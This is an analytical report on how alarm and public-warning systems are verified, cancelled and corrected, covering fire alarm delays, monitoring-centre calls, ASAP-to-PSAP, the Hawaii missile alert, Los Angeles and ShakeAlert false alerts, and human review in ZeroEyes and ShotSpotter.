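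NFPA 72 mentions a second form of presignal, in which the equipment delays the general alarm by more than a minute. Rietz lists this as an alternative to human action. The U.S. Fire Administration also describes a built-in delay, but says someone must then intervene to sound the alarm. A missing guard matters much less if the panel sounds the general alarm by itself after the delay, so an owner with a "presignal system" should ask which form it is.

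The 15-second step is the clever part of the positive alarm sequence, because the long delay starts only if someone acknowledges the alarm within that time. With an ordinary veto window, everybody waits the full period even if no reviewer is there. A school that held gun alerts back for three minutes of review could add the same step, so that staff received an alert after 15 seconds if no reviewer had acknowledged it. The drawback is that staff would get every false alert raised while the reviewers' desk was empty.

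An acknowledgement proves only that somebody pressed a button. A guard who presses it out of habit and doesn't investigate can delay the alarm for a real fire by three minutes. Three minutes is also short for a proper investigation. A guard who spends 30 seconds looking around has 75 seconds to walk each way, enough for about 110 metres at a brisk pace. With a radio and a colleague at the panel, the guard could go roughly twice as far, because there would be no need to walk back before the time ran out. Rietz thinks the code asks a lot of these "trained personnel", who must know the building, recognise each type of detector and decide correctly before resetting anything. However, the 2016 edition that Rietz was explaining doesn't define the term.

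Designers also have to watch for delays that add up. A smoke detector can have a verification feature that resets it and waits up to a minute to see whether the smoke persists. Putting that feature before a positive alarm sequence would lengthen the worst-case delay from 195 seconds to 255. Rietz says the code's official handbook warns against such compounded delays, and Consulting-Specifying Engineer calls the combination risky.

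The codes generally favour the design that sounds automatically. NFPA 101, the association's code for safe escape from buildings, permits the positive alarm sequence in selected types of building but allows presignal only in some existing ones. Presignal also applies to everything on a control panel, whereas a theatre can use the positive alarm sequence for its stage detectors alone, and only during performances. Neither arrangement is meant to fix a system that keeps raising false alarms. Rietz advises owners with that problem to repair the system, because staff who have learned to expect false alarms are unreliable when there is a real fire.

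### Calling the customer first

Once a signal leaves the building, an operator at the monitoring centre can still stop it from reaching the police or fire service. For burglar alarms, the operator tries twice to reach a contact for the property, which the trade calls enhanced call verification. If an authorised person answers and says they set the alarm off by mistake, the operator can close the case. If nobody answers, the operator normally passes the alarm on. This is a veto design whose window lasts about as long as two phone calls. An unanswered call is weak evidence of a burglary, though, because calls are equally likely to go unanswered whether a burglar or a drifting balloon set off the motion sensor.

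Operators can also tell dispatchers how much they know about an alarm. The Monitoring Association, the trade body for monitoring companies, describes a scale for burglar alarms in its *Guideline for Alarm Validation Scoring (AVS-01) Integration Within Automated Secure Alarm Protocol* (2023). At level 0, the operator makes no call for service. Level 1 is a call with no further information, as when nobody answers the phone. Level 2 means that somebody is probably or certainly on the site, level 3 that they appear to threaten property, and level 4 that they appear to threaten life. Dispatchers can use the levels to decide how urgently to respond, so an operator with doubts has options besides making an ordinary police call or none.

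Fire alarms leave operators less time for conversation. *Fire & Life Safety*, a column in SecurityInfoWatch, describes the time limits in the 2010 to 2016 editions of NFPA 72. The signal has up to 90 seconds to reach the monitoring centre, and the operator should start passing it on within another 90 seconds. From 2013, a fire department could require operators to verify alarms from properties with too many false alarms. The columnist estimates that this could increase the total time from three minutes to four and a half.

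The 2016 rules for these calls are designed to make it easier to confirm a fire than to deny one. Anyone who answers the phone at the property can confirm a fire, but only an authorised person with a PIN can declare the alarm false and stop the operator from calling the fire department. If the operator can't tell from the conversation whether there is a fire, they make the call. They also call if an employee says the alarm was caused by burnt toast but doesn't know the PIN. This seems reasonable, because someone without a PIN might be mistaken about the rest of the building or might have lit the fire.

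Industry figures give a rough idea of how much these verification calls achieve. An old course outline from the Florida Building Commission cites a survey by the monitoring companies' association, in which monitoring filtered out 90% of false activations. The outline also says that 98% of the remaining dispatches were false alarms. The two figures are compatible. If 98 of every 100 alarms that reach the police are false, and those 98 are the 10% that monitoring missed, customers must have set off about 980 false alarms. If operators never stopped a real alarm, verification would have raised the share of genuine emergencies tenfold, from about 0.2% of activations to 2% of dispatches.

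These figures are old, and they come from the industry whose service they describe. But the second has hardly changed. Motorola Solutions, which sells dispatch software, says 96% of alarm calls in and around Cleveland are false.

### Sending the alarm straight to the dispatcher

An operator who decides to pass an alarm on has traditionally phoned the local dispatch centre, which American officials call a public safety answering point (PSAP). A service called ASAP-to-PSAP, which uses the Automated Secure Alarm Protocol (ASAP), replaces the phone call with a message between computers. *ASAP-to-PSAP Case Study on Standards and Outcomes* (Hobgood and Ward, 2017) describes how it works. Hobgood managed the project for Richmond, Virginia, one of the first users, and has advised software vendors on it, so the account is well informed and favourable to the service.

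The operator's message travels through a secure police network to the dispatch centre's software. The software checks that the address lies in its area and that it recognises the type of alarm. If both checks pass, it creates an incident, returns the incident's number and puts the alarm in the dispatcher's queue, without anyone at the centre handling it. According to The Monitoring Association, creating and acknowledging the incident usually takes under five seconds. A phone call took between a minute and a half and three minutes, and Richmond sometimes kept alarm companies on hold for eight to ten minutes. If the software rejects the message, the operator phones the centre instead. Operators at the monitoring company RRMS wait up to a minute for an answer before phoning.

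A cancellation follows the same route. The monitoring centre sends the dispatch software an "update" message with the incident number and a request for cancellation. The software replies with an acceptance if it has added the update to the incident record, or a rejection if it couldn't, usually because somebody had already closed the incident. Neither reply shows that a dispatcher has read the request or that a patrol car has turned round. Hobgood and Ward accurately call the message a *request*. Its delivery is automatic, but the override remains procedural because a dispatcher has to act on it.

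Still, it is a much better procedural override than a text message to fifteen phones. The cancellation appears in the record the dispatcher is already using, and some software lets officers exchange these messages with the monitoring centre from their cars. The incident number matters most because it links the cancellation to the right alert, and the phone call to the precinct about Kenwood had no such number.

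ASAP speeds up both alarms and cancellations, so its overall effect on false dispatches is hard to predict. In the case of the resident who forgot the alarm, the panel reports it one minute after the door opens. If the operator then spends 90 seconds on two unanswered calls, the incident reaches the dispatcher's queue about 2:35 (minutes and seconds) after the door opens with ASAP, or between 4:00 and 5:30 by phone. If the resident finds the code at 3:30, an operator who is still on hold can simply hang up, but an operator using ASAP has to request a cancellation. The phone delay therefore gives the resident extra time to cancel, although nobody designed it for that purpose. Once an alarm is in the queue, however, an operator with only a phone might spend another few minutes on hold trying to withdraw it.

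Some dispatch centres have shortened the time further. Hobgood and Ward note that some software can assign units automatically for certain kinds of incident, so the dispatcher cannot wait for a cancellation. *Automated Secure Alarm Protocol Reduces 9-1-1 Processing & Responses Times* (2011), an article by Hobgood for APCO International, the association of emergency communications officials, reports that Richmond copies high-priority alarms to the computers in its police cars. Officers can then head for the address before a dispatcher has spoken to them. The city credits ASAP with at least four arrests of burglary suspects. But every screen that shows an alarm early must also show its cancellation, or the Kenwood problem will recur inside a police car.

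The levels that describe how serious a burglar alarm is have a similar weakness. The Monitoring Association's guideline requires operators to work out the level before they send the alarm. But the version of ASAP in use when the guideline appeared had no field for the level, so it had to follow as an update after the dispatch software had accepted the alarm. The guideline advises dispatch centres to allow for this "slight delay". For a few seconds, an alarm with an armed intruder on video looks the same as one about which nothing is known. A 2021 version of the standard has dedicated fields, but in December 2023 the association had no date for introducing it.

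The measured benefits of ASAP concern workload. In Houston, call-takers had to create 10% fewer alarm incidents in the first few months, when only three monitoring companies were connected. Before ASAP, Washington, DC, averaged three phone calls per alarm. Anoka County, Minnesota, saves about 30 staff hours a month, its director of emergency communications told Security Today in 2025. Richmond's claim that "not a single mistake has occurred" refers to errors such as misspelt streets and transposed house numbers. The agencies supplied all these results themselves, and none of the results measure false dispatches.

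ASAP alone is unlikely to reduce false dispatches. Hobgood and Ward stress that it doesn't change what operators must do before they contact a dispatch centre, so the same false alarms pass through and arrive sooner. It also covers only a small part of the country. The City of Champaign's *METCAD 9-1-1 Enhances Efficiency with Implementation of ASAP to PSAP* (2024) reports that the centre for Champaign County, Illinois, became the 148th to join in October 2024. That would be about 2.5% of the 5,874 such centres in the United States in 2017, although members such as Houston and Washington handle far more alarms than most. At centres that haven't joined, a cancellation still depends on somebody answering the phone.

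### Countdowns after a crash

Crash detection in phones uses a veto design because the person who needs help may be unconscious or unable to reach the screen to approve a call. When an iPhone's sensors register what looks like a severe car crash, the phone sounds an alarm and shows a countdown. Unless the user dismisses it within 20 seconds, the phone calls the emergency number and plays a recorded message with its location. A lack of response to this alert is much better evidence of trouble than an unanswered call from a monitoring centre to a house, which may just be empty.

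A user's failure to cancel the call is imperfect evidence of an emergency. Skiers and roller coaster riders have set off Apple's Crash Detection with falls and sharp turns, then missed the alarm and vibration because the phone was buried in a jacket. Dispatch centres near ski resorts reported many such calls in the winter after Apple introduced the feature in 2022. A longer countdown would give these people more time to notice, but it would delay help for those who are badly hurt. A louder alarm or stronger vibration would help the skiers without causing that delay.

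The user can stop the phone's automatic call by dismissing the countdown, a technical override that still leaves passengers and passing drivers free to call for help. Once the call connects, the user has to stay on the line and explain that nobody is hurt, because hanging up leaves the dispatcher with a reported crash and no one to ask about it. The European Union's eCall system, required in new car models since 2018, relies on that conversation from the start. After a serious collision, the car calls 112, sends its position and opens a voice line so the operator can ask the occupants what happened. If nobody answers, the operator still knows where to send the ambulance.

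## Can a warning be taken back once it has been sent?

A dispatcher who has sent an ambulance to a false crash report can radio the crew to turn back. A public warning is harder to take back because it can reach every phone, television and radio in a county within seconds, and the sender has no list of who saw it. Once the warning is out, a correction has to reach the same people by the same channels and convince them before they act.

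American warnings travel through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs. A state or county officer writes an alert in commercial software and sends it to IPAWS. The system authenticates the alert and distributes it to mobile phones, broadcasters, weather radio and internet services (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

Most alerting software has a cancel command. According to FEMA's *Updating and Canceling Alerts* (2020), cancelling stops cell towers from repeating an alert and removes it from live feeds, but doesn't notify the public. To tell people about a mistake, an agency must send another alert. The software vendor OnSolve offers an "update" command that cancels the old alert and sends a new one in a single step, but FEMA warns that not every vendor's product can cancel or update. Cancelling a burglar alarm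 is different because the signal reaches an operator who can act on it.

A correction or cancellation will probably reach fewer people than the original warning. A phone whose owner has left the area or switched alerts off won't receive it. Radio and television stations can choose whether to carry state and local alerts, and FEMA expects they will probably not forward updates or cancellations. FEMA therefore advises agencies to send corrections over every system that carried the mistake, and to tell the media and the police.

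### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, during a drill, an officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent the whole state a ballistic missile warning that ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The night supervisor had phoned the day shift, pretending to be the military's Pacific Command, and played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained the words "this is not a drill". The officer at the alert terminal later reported hearing only the second phrase. The other officers in the room understood that it was an exercise.

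The software made the mistake easy because test and live alerts shared one drop-down menu and the same confirmation question, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" A minute after clicking "yes", the officer heard the alert arrive on their own phone. Maui Now's *FCC Report* (2018) reproduces a timeline by Federal Communications Commission (FCC) staff, which explains the delay as follows.

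| Time | Length | What the agency was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07–8:12 | 5 minutes | Realising that the alert was live, informing officials and cancelling it |
| 8:12–8:27 | 15 minutes | Telephoning counties and broadcasters, and posting on social media |
| 8:27–8:31 | 4 minutes | Choosing a type of message for the correction and consulting FEMA |
| 8:31–8:45 | 14 minutes | Writing and issuing the correction |

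The software could cancel the alert, but staff had to improvise to do it. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the state's own inquiry, describes a supervisor telling the officer who had sent the alert to cancel it. The officer sat without responding, so a colleague took over the mouse. The cancellation, which Oliveira puts at 8:13, kept the alert from reaching phones that had been off or out of range, but it did not remove the warning from phones that had already received it.

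The software could also have sent a correction straight away, since it had just sent the alert by the same route. Chris Leonard, president of the Hawaii Association of Broadcasters, made this point at an April 2018 hearing, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025). The agency had no text or procedure for a correction. Its missile checklist had 20 steps, none for a false alert, and staff had practised it 26 times. The agency's own planners had already noticed that the checklist needed an "all clear" section. Oliveira concluded that the delay would not have happened if somebody had written one in the previous two months.

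Staff therefore had to work out what to send while calls from the public jammed their phone lines. Each broadcast alert carries an event code for the type of emergency. Staff decided not to reuse the false alert's code and chose "Civil Emergency Message" instead. They then telephoned FEMA because they believed they had to consult it before issuing a code. FEMA said afterwards that Hawaii had held the authority to cancel or retract its own warnings since 2012 (McAvoy and Jones, 2018, *FEMA says Hawaii didn't need approval to retract missile alert*).

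Oliveira lists this mistaken belief among the causes of the delay, but it accounts for only a small part of the delay on the FCC's timeline. Choosing the code and reaching FEMA took about four minutes, and once someone at FEMA answered, everybody agreed within 45 seconds. The belief may have caused more delay than that if it discouraged staff from trying earlier. Senator Brian Schatz, who chaired the hearing, said staff were "frozen in time" and worried about breaking federal procedures. Even so, a prepared correction would have saved far more time than understanding FEMA's role better, because staff could have sent it as soon as they knew the alert was false.

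The first official notice to the public appeared on social media at 8:20. Governor David Ige retweeted it four minutes later, and explained afterwards that he hadn't known his Twitter password. A tweet reaches far fewer people through an account's followers than an alert sent to every phone in Hawaii, and those who see it have to weigh it against an official alert that says it is not a drill.

These minutes mattered because a missile from North Korea would take about 20 minutes to arrive, and the military would need about five of them to identify the target. Major General Arthur Logan, the agency's director, told the hearing that this left Hawaii about 15 minutes of warning. Anyone who believed the alert would have expected the missile by about 8:22. The tweet came just before that time, and the correction reached phones 23 minutes after it. By then people had already acted on the warning.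 Representative Colleen Hanabusa recalled the image of a father putting his child into a storm drain.

The alert also set off other alarms. A military duty officer who received it on a phone sounded the sirens at Pearl Harbor and at a second site in Wahiawa, although Pacific Command knew that nobody had launched a missile. Hanabusa said that workers fled the base, and that a television banner reading "PACOM confirms" made the threat more convincing. Cancelling the original alert did not stop the sirens, which the military had to turn off separately.

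### The missing map in Los Angeles County

On 9 January 2025, with several large wildfires burning, Los Angeles County staff sent an evacuation warning at 3:56 p.m. for a few zones near the new Kenneth Fire. They had selected the right alert and the right zones, but the warning went to an area with nearly 10 million people in it.

An alert to phones must include a county code. The sender can add a polygon, a shape on a map that narrows the alert to part of the county. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025) attributes the error in the Kenneth Fire alert to Genasys software, which failed to upload the polygon to the wireless alert channel. Without the polygon, the message was still a valid warning for the entire county. That default is defensible, since warning too many people about a fire is usually better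 than warning none. But the software didn't tell staff that the polygon was missing, so they couldn't decide whether to warn the whole county.

Genasys blames a network disruption but could not reproduce the error. Garcia's office suggested that the county's independent reviewers examine that explanation. Their review omitted the false alert, and a county official told KNX News that its scope covered only two other fires (*L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*).

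Staff cancelled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds, about half the time it took in Hawaii, and sent a corrected message 20 minutes later. The correction was harder to write than Hawaii's because the warning did apply to some recipients. An unqualified "disregard" sent to the whole county could have persuaded people beside the fire to stay at home. Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that the follow-up informed people outside the immediate Kenneth Fire area that the warning did not apply to them. According to LAist, the follow-up named the West Hills neighbourhood and was "just as loud and jarring" as the original, which made it hard to miss.

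Campus Safety Magazine's *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic* (2025) quotes the original message, which announced an evacuation warning "in your area" without naming a place. A recipient in Long Beach couldn't tell from it that the fire was on the other side of the county. If the message had named West Hills, many recipients could have spotted the mistake without waiting for a correction.

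Cancelling, the only control county staff had, didn't end the problem either. Over the next few days, phones kept receiving old alerts, including some from other agencies, while the county's software and outside tracking services showed no active ones. Staff asked FEMA and Genasys for help, but 6abc's *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion* quotes an email saying that "so far all efforts have been unsuccessful". The county initially thought cell towers were sending stored messages as their power returned. Garcia's office later rejected that explanation and blamed overloaded networks, long alert durations and the lack of unique message identifiers.

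### An earthquake warning with no time for a check

ShakeAlert, the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) earthquake warning system, sends warnings without waiting for a person to approve them. Its sensors detect the first waves from an earthquake, and its software sends warnings meant to reach people before the stronger shaking does. Just after 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, it warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened.

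USGS's automatically generated *Post-ShakeAlert Message Summary* (2025) lists predicted arrival times for shaking of about 7 seconds after the message in Carson City, 12 seconds in Reno and 15 seconds in South Lake Tahoe. If a seismologist had first taken ten seconds to examine the readings, and the earthquake had been real, the warning would have left three seconds too late for Carson City and given Reno two seconds, minus the time it takes to reach a phone. The system already has little time to spare. In a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake about 39 miles from Carson City, the first message went out 16.3 seconds after the ground began to move, according to USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert Message Summary* (2024).

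The checking therefore has to happen in software. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the false alert to five seismometers. Faulty communications garbled the data from three, the fourth malfunctioned, and the fifth picked up local noise in a city. The software has safeguards against such signals, but they "proved insufficient". USGS is changing how the software recognises false triggers while keeping the requirement for speed. Staff can make those changes between earthquakes, but they can't veto an individual warning.

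USGS withdrew the alert manually, announcing on X that the alerts "are cancelled" and deleting the earthquake from its websites and data feeds. Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, puts the cancellation "several minutes" after the alert, while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* puts it at roughly an hour. An automatic summary created at 8:12 still listed the earthquake. The warning had gone out through federal phone alerts, the MyShake app and phones' operating systems, but the agency's later account mentions no correction through any of them.

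The lack of a correction did less harm than it would have in Hawaii, because people in Carson City could tell within seconds that the ground wasn't shaking, while people in Honolulu had to wait a quarter of an hour to see that no missile had arrived. But the alert also reached the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles away, where people couldn't tell from the lack of shaking whether Nevada was safe. In a letter published by the Office of Congressman Kevin Mullin (2025), members of Congress reported confusion among emergency managers as well as the public. A prompt correction would be most useful to those managers, who may be deciding whether to send help.

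### Do extra checks slow real warnings?

Hawaii's emergency agency decided to require two authorised officers to sign in and validate every alert and test, and it prepared a correction to send to phones and broadcasters. Within two weeks it had added an "all clear" option to the alert menu. The software vendor gave test and live alerts different colours.

Two-person confirmation would almost certainly have prevented the missile alert. Nicole McGinnis of the FCC pointed out at the Senate hearing that the sender was the only officer who believed the threat was real. A second confirmation would not have helped in Los Angeles, because the second officer would have seen the correct map and approved it. Genasys has instead added a warning that appears when an alert is about to go to the whole county. This will help only if the software checks the message it actually transmits, because staff had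 selected the right area. *EBS IPAWS Alerting Best Practices*, a guide from another vendor, Everbridge, shows staff how to confirm that a polygon went out, but only after the alert has been sent.

The county has also added the date and time to its message templates, which should help people recognise an old alert that reappears. The FCC has given phone companies until December 2026 to link alerts to a map showing the emergency and the recipient's position. That would help people judge most warnings, but if the map had relied on the same missing polygon, it would have shown all of Los Angeles County as in danger.

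A second sign-off delays real warnings, and how much that matters depends on how long the warning is useful. A 30-second confirmation would use a thirtieth of Hawaii's 15 minutes, which is a small loss compared with a statewide panic. In Carson City, Reno or South Lake Tahoe, it would take longer than the entire predicted warning time.

A more serious danger is that the second person is missing or hesitates, so a real warning never goes out. Peter Gaynor, a vice president at OnSolve, writes that officials are increasingly sending life-saving alerts late or not at all, including in the fire that destroyed Lahaina, on Maui. He thinks the people who must send them lack confidence that doing so will turn out well. Requiring a second person's approval could make a nervous officer slower, or bolder because someone else shares the responsibility. False alerts can also make people trust real ones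 less. Lisa Fowlkes, who led the FCC's public safety bureau, told Congress that the "cry of 'wolf'" in Hawaii had damaged the credibility of alerts (Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*).

The sensible compromise is to require a second person's approval only when a mistake would do great harm and there is time to ask. McGinnis said the FCC would recommend this for high-impact alerts that affect a large share of the population. Logan likewise planned to limit a further authentication step to very specific alerts, such as one for a missile, because it adds complexity. Corrections need separate treatment because a rule that covers "every alert" also covers the message withdrawing a false one, so a missing colleague could prolong the panic. But a correction shouldn't be too easy to send, since a mistaken all-clear during a real attack would bring people out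 of shelter.

A two-person rule can be purely procedural, so that the system still works if someone ignores it. The officer who sounded the sirens at Pearl Harbor was supposed to validate the alert with another duty officer first, but skipped that step, and the sirens worked anyway. Oliveira recommended that Hawaii's software require a supervisor's password, which would make the second person a technical requirement. Rear Admiral Patrick Piercey, speaking for Pacific Command, conceded that the siren officer had decided wrongly but was reluctant to "squash initiative" in officers who may face situations the rules don't cover. That is a fair reason to allow an exception for emergencies, but a weak one for skipping a phone call when there are 15 minutes to make it.

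National requirements have been slow to follow. In November 2018, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2018) found that FEMA recommended but did not require that alerting software be able to preview and cancel messages. FEMA expected to act on the findings by October 2019, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *New missile alert report urges FEMA to make changes* (2018). A year after that date, FEMA was still warning in its guidance that some products had no cancel function. In May 2025, Garcia's office reported that FEMA had not fully implemented the certification of users and vendors that Congress had ordered five years earlier. The FCC's nine proposed types of multilingual template cover severe weather and tests, and the agency declined to add evacuation messages (Federal Register, 2025).

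In a letter to the state legislature, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2019) said it had since shelved the missile warning programme for which the state designed its new checks, and no longer had a specific protocol for a missile alert. Staff would handle one under the general procedure for rare emergencies while federal officials and Congress debated who should send it.

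## How well does human review work before police or ambulances are sent?

Hawaii's second officer checks a colleague's message, but reviewers in police and ambulance dispatch more often check a machine's output, such as an image that software has labelled as a gun or a sound it has labelled as a gunshot. Vendors tend to call this "human verification", a term that can mean anything from a glance at one image to several minutes of questions.

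### The clarinet lockdown

On 9 December 2025, software from the Pennsylvania company ZeroEyes flagged a student carrying a clarinet in a hallway at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The student was dressed as a military film character, in camouflage and a tactical vest, for a Christmas-themed dress-up day. According to the police report, quoted in News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), the clarinet was held "in the position of a shouldered rifle". The school went into lockdown, and an officer searched the classrooms for a gunman.

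A person had approved the alert. ZeroEyes uses an approval design, in which its own analysts review what the software flags before the customer is alerted. The analysts are mostly former soldiers and police officers. They can't study a picture for long because the company promises to alert police within seconds. Co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post, in *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), that analysts should send the alert when unsure because customers want it "if you have a fraction of a doubt".

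Under that rule, the analyst did nothing wrong, and Alaimo denied that the company had made an error. The superintendent also said the system had worked as intended. But such a cautious rule limits the review to removing pictures that plainly contain no gun, so anything that resembles one gets through, including a clarinet on a shoulder.

A slower check was more accurate. While the officer was searching, dispatchers took a closer look and radioed that the rifle might be a band instrument. The officer went to the band room, where students were hiding, and found the clarinet. The Post says the dispatchers re-examined the flagged image, while News 6 says they reviewed the school's cameras, which would have given them more information than the analyst had. Either way, the information that could have prevented the search was available within minutes.

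Someone at the school might have recognised the costume even faster, because the staff knew it was dress-up day and an analyst at the company's headquarters probably didn't. Neither news report mentions anyone at the school checking the picture before the lockdown. The principal's letter to parents says the student's pose "triggered the Code Red to activate", which doesn't make clear whether a person or a computer started the lockdown. Baltimore County's reviewers do make such a check, and at Kenwood they reached the right answer in about two minutes, but the police came anyway.

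ZeroEyes says that it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district whose system identified six real firearms. These numbers show that the software can find guns, but we can't calculate how often the analysts were wrong without knowing how many alerts they approved. The analysts also can't catch a gun that the software misses. In the Antioch High School shooting, the gunman was too far from the cameras for the school's software to detect the weapon, so there was no image for anyone to review.

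### Less than a minute to judge a bang

ShotSpotter is the leading gunshot detection system in the United States. Its maker, SoundThinking, mounts microphones on buildings and street poles and has reviewers judge the sounds they pick up. According to the New York Police Department's policy, *ShotSpotter* (2026), when at least three sensors pick up a sharp bang, the system calculates where it came from and sends the company's review centre a recording that includes one second before the bang and one second after it. An algorithm classifies the sound first, and the City of San Francisco (2021) explains that incidents go to the reviewers if the result is a match for gunfire.

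Reviewers listen to the clip and look at the shape of the sound wave, the number of sensors that detected it and the direction it travelled. They are supposed to finish in under 60 seconds. If they choose "gunshot", the police receive an alert. Staff in the NYPD's operations division then notify the communications section, where somebody creates a dispatch job by hand and a dispatcher assigns a car. In June 2023 the average alert reached the police 43 seconds after the bang. It took another 50 seconds to dispatch officers, who needed three minutes to arrive.

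A reviewer who rejects a sound stops that alert, which makes the company's check a technical override. The city's own steps are weaker. Police can look at nearby street cameras, but NYPD policy doesn't require this before dispatch. In Chicago, which used ShotSpotter until September 2024, an analyst at a police district centre had to report each alert to the city's dispatch office before it sent a car. But the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) notes that officers had the alerts on their phones and could respond without an assignment, so a car could still arrive if a dispatcher had doubts and withheld the assignment.

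The best account of how reviewers decide is a confidential 19-page manual that the Associated Press obtained in 2023. It tells them to consider whether the sound has the cadence of gunfire, whether the pattern on the screen looks like "a sideways Christmas tree", and whether they feel 100% certain. Audio that is compelling enough may outweigh everything else. On paper, this standard is far stricter than the "fraction of a doubt" rule for school cameras. Robert Maher, a gunshot acoustics expert at Montana State University who read the manual, warned that some recordings are just a series of pings and that "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot".

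ShotSpotter's reviewers can also change the algorithm's label to or from gunshot, whereas analysts who review gun images can only reject an alert. In a Chicago murder case, the algorithm had labelled a noise a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer changed the label to gunshot. The defendant, Michael Williams, spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence. The dismissal doesn't show whether the algorithm or the reviewer was right about the noise.

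The company said in 2021 that its reviewers disagreed with the algorithm about 10% of the time. This figure doesn't show how much the reviewers help, although it is sometimes taken that way. Review could reduce errors or add them, depending on how often the reviewers are right when they disagree. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist, asked whether the system with a reviewer outperforms the system alone, and said the company should run a validation study to find out. Such a study would be fairly easy to design. Testers could fire guns and set off fireworks at recorded times and places, then check whether the algorithm's labels or the reviewers' were more accurate.

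SoundThinking says that human review improves accuracy and that its overall accuracy is 97%, a figure checked by an analytics firm it commissioned. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), an article in the Stanford Technology Law Review, calls the company's testing flawed and its error claims unreliable. Part of the problem is that nobody has a record of every shot fired. The University of Michigan's *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (2026) notes that Detroit has no estimate of the true number of gunshots in the areas with sensors.

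In June 2023, New York police reached the scene 98 seconds sooner after a ShotSpotter alert than after a 911 call about shots outdoors. Another 30 seconds of review would have used up less than a third of that lead, but the reviewer would only have been replaying the same few seconds of audio. A street camera or a second witness would add new evidence, but arranging that takes longer than 30 seconds.

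### What an unconfirmed alert shows

Two city watchdogs have examined what police found when they responded to alerts. In Chicago, the Inspector General reviewed 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts that reviewers had approved between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. Another 8,346 had no recorded outcome. The office concluded that responses to the alerts rarely produced documented evidence of a gun crime, but it also said, in the words of the Associated Press, that police record-keeping was "obstructing a meaningful analysis".

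New York's figures are more useful because they separate alerts that officers found to be false from alerts they couldn't confirm or rule out. The table shows the June 2023 outcomes from the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*.

| What officers found | Alerts | Share | Average time on scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a shooting | 122 | 13% | Not given |
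| Another cause, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% | 20 minutes |
| Nothing either way | 771 | 82% | 32 minutes |

The reviewers were therefore wrong in at least 5% of cases and at most 87%, depending on what caused the 771 unexplained bangs. Both sides tend to ignore this uncertainty. The audit traced only 47 of that month's alerts to an innocent noise, but Brad Lander, the Comptroller, said when releasing it that "chasing down car backfires and construction noise does not make us safer" (Fox 5 New York's *Most alerts from the NYPD's gunfire detection system are unconfirmed shootings*). An officer can easily find nothing after a real shot, because a revolver keeps its spent casings and people who have fired a gun illegally usually leave before police arrive. The NYPD says detectives sometimes confirm a shooting later, but it doesn't record how often.

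Calls from residents don't reliably show whether alerts were real gunfire either. Only 607 of Sacramento's 4,136 alerts between 2020 and 2024, about 15%, came with a call from a resident, according to the City of Sacramento's *Gunfire Detection System* (2025). City staff presented this as part of the technology's success, since it had apparently found thousands of shootings that nobody reported, but the percentage would also be low if many of the alerts were fireworks. Chicago's Inspector General cites a Brookings Institution estimate that residents of Washington, DC, reported only 12.4% of shootings by phone. That research used ShotSpotter's detections to count the shootings, so every false alert would have lowered the percentage.

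Some unreported shootings are real. In New York, 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings had no matching 911 call, and the true share is probably higher because a call can help confirm an alert. In Kansas City, researchers found that police collected more ballistic evidence after ShotSpotter arrived but did not solve a larger share of gun crimes (Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*). A dispatcher who always waited for a 911 call before sending police would miss at least a quarter of the shootings the system is meant to detect.

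SoundThinking (2024) replied to the New York audit with a 47-page letter. It objected to the phrase "very low rates of confirmed shots detected", and argued that the audit had ignored what matters most, which is whether police learn of gunfire at once and can respond quickly and safely. The company is right that an unconfirmed alert isn't a proven mistake. Its other defence is much weaker. It says that ShotSpotter nearly always beats the 90% accuracy standard in its contract, but the contract calculates that score as follows:

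score = published alerts / (published alerts + missed shootings + false negatives)

*Missed shootings* are those the sensors never picked up, and *false negatives* are those the software or a reviewer wrongly dismissed. False alarms count as published alerts rather than errors, so each one raises the score. In February 2022 the company published 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and dismissed 5, for a score of 78%. If its reviewers had also approved 165 firecrackers that month, the score would have reached the required 90% (270 out of 300). There is no sign that anyone did this, but the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* criticizes the contract for giving the company a significant incentive to over-report, with no penalty for a false alert.

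The audit does provide rare data on real shootings that the system failed to flag. In 2022, police told the company about 57 Manhattan shootings that its sensors had picked up but its software or staff had wrongly dismissed, and another 156 that the sensors had missed. The audit doesn't separate the reviewers' errors from the software's, and neither total includes shootings that nobody reported.

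New York police spent about 427 hours in June 2023 on alerts that reviewers had approved but officers couldn't confirm or found to be false, or twice that if officers went in pairs. In Chicago, the Inspector General found reports in which officers justified stopping people partly by the general number of ShotSpotter alerts in the neighbourhood, rather than by a particular alert. A firecracker that a reviewer mistakenly approved as gunfire could therefore help to justify a search months later.

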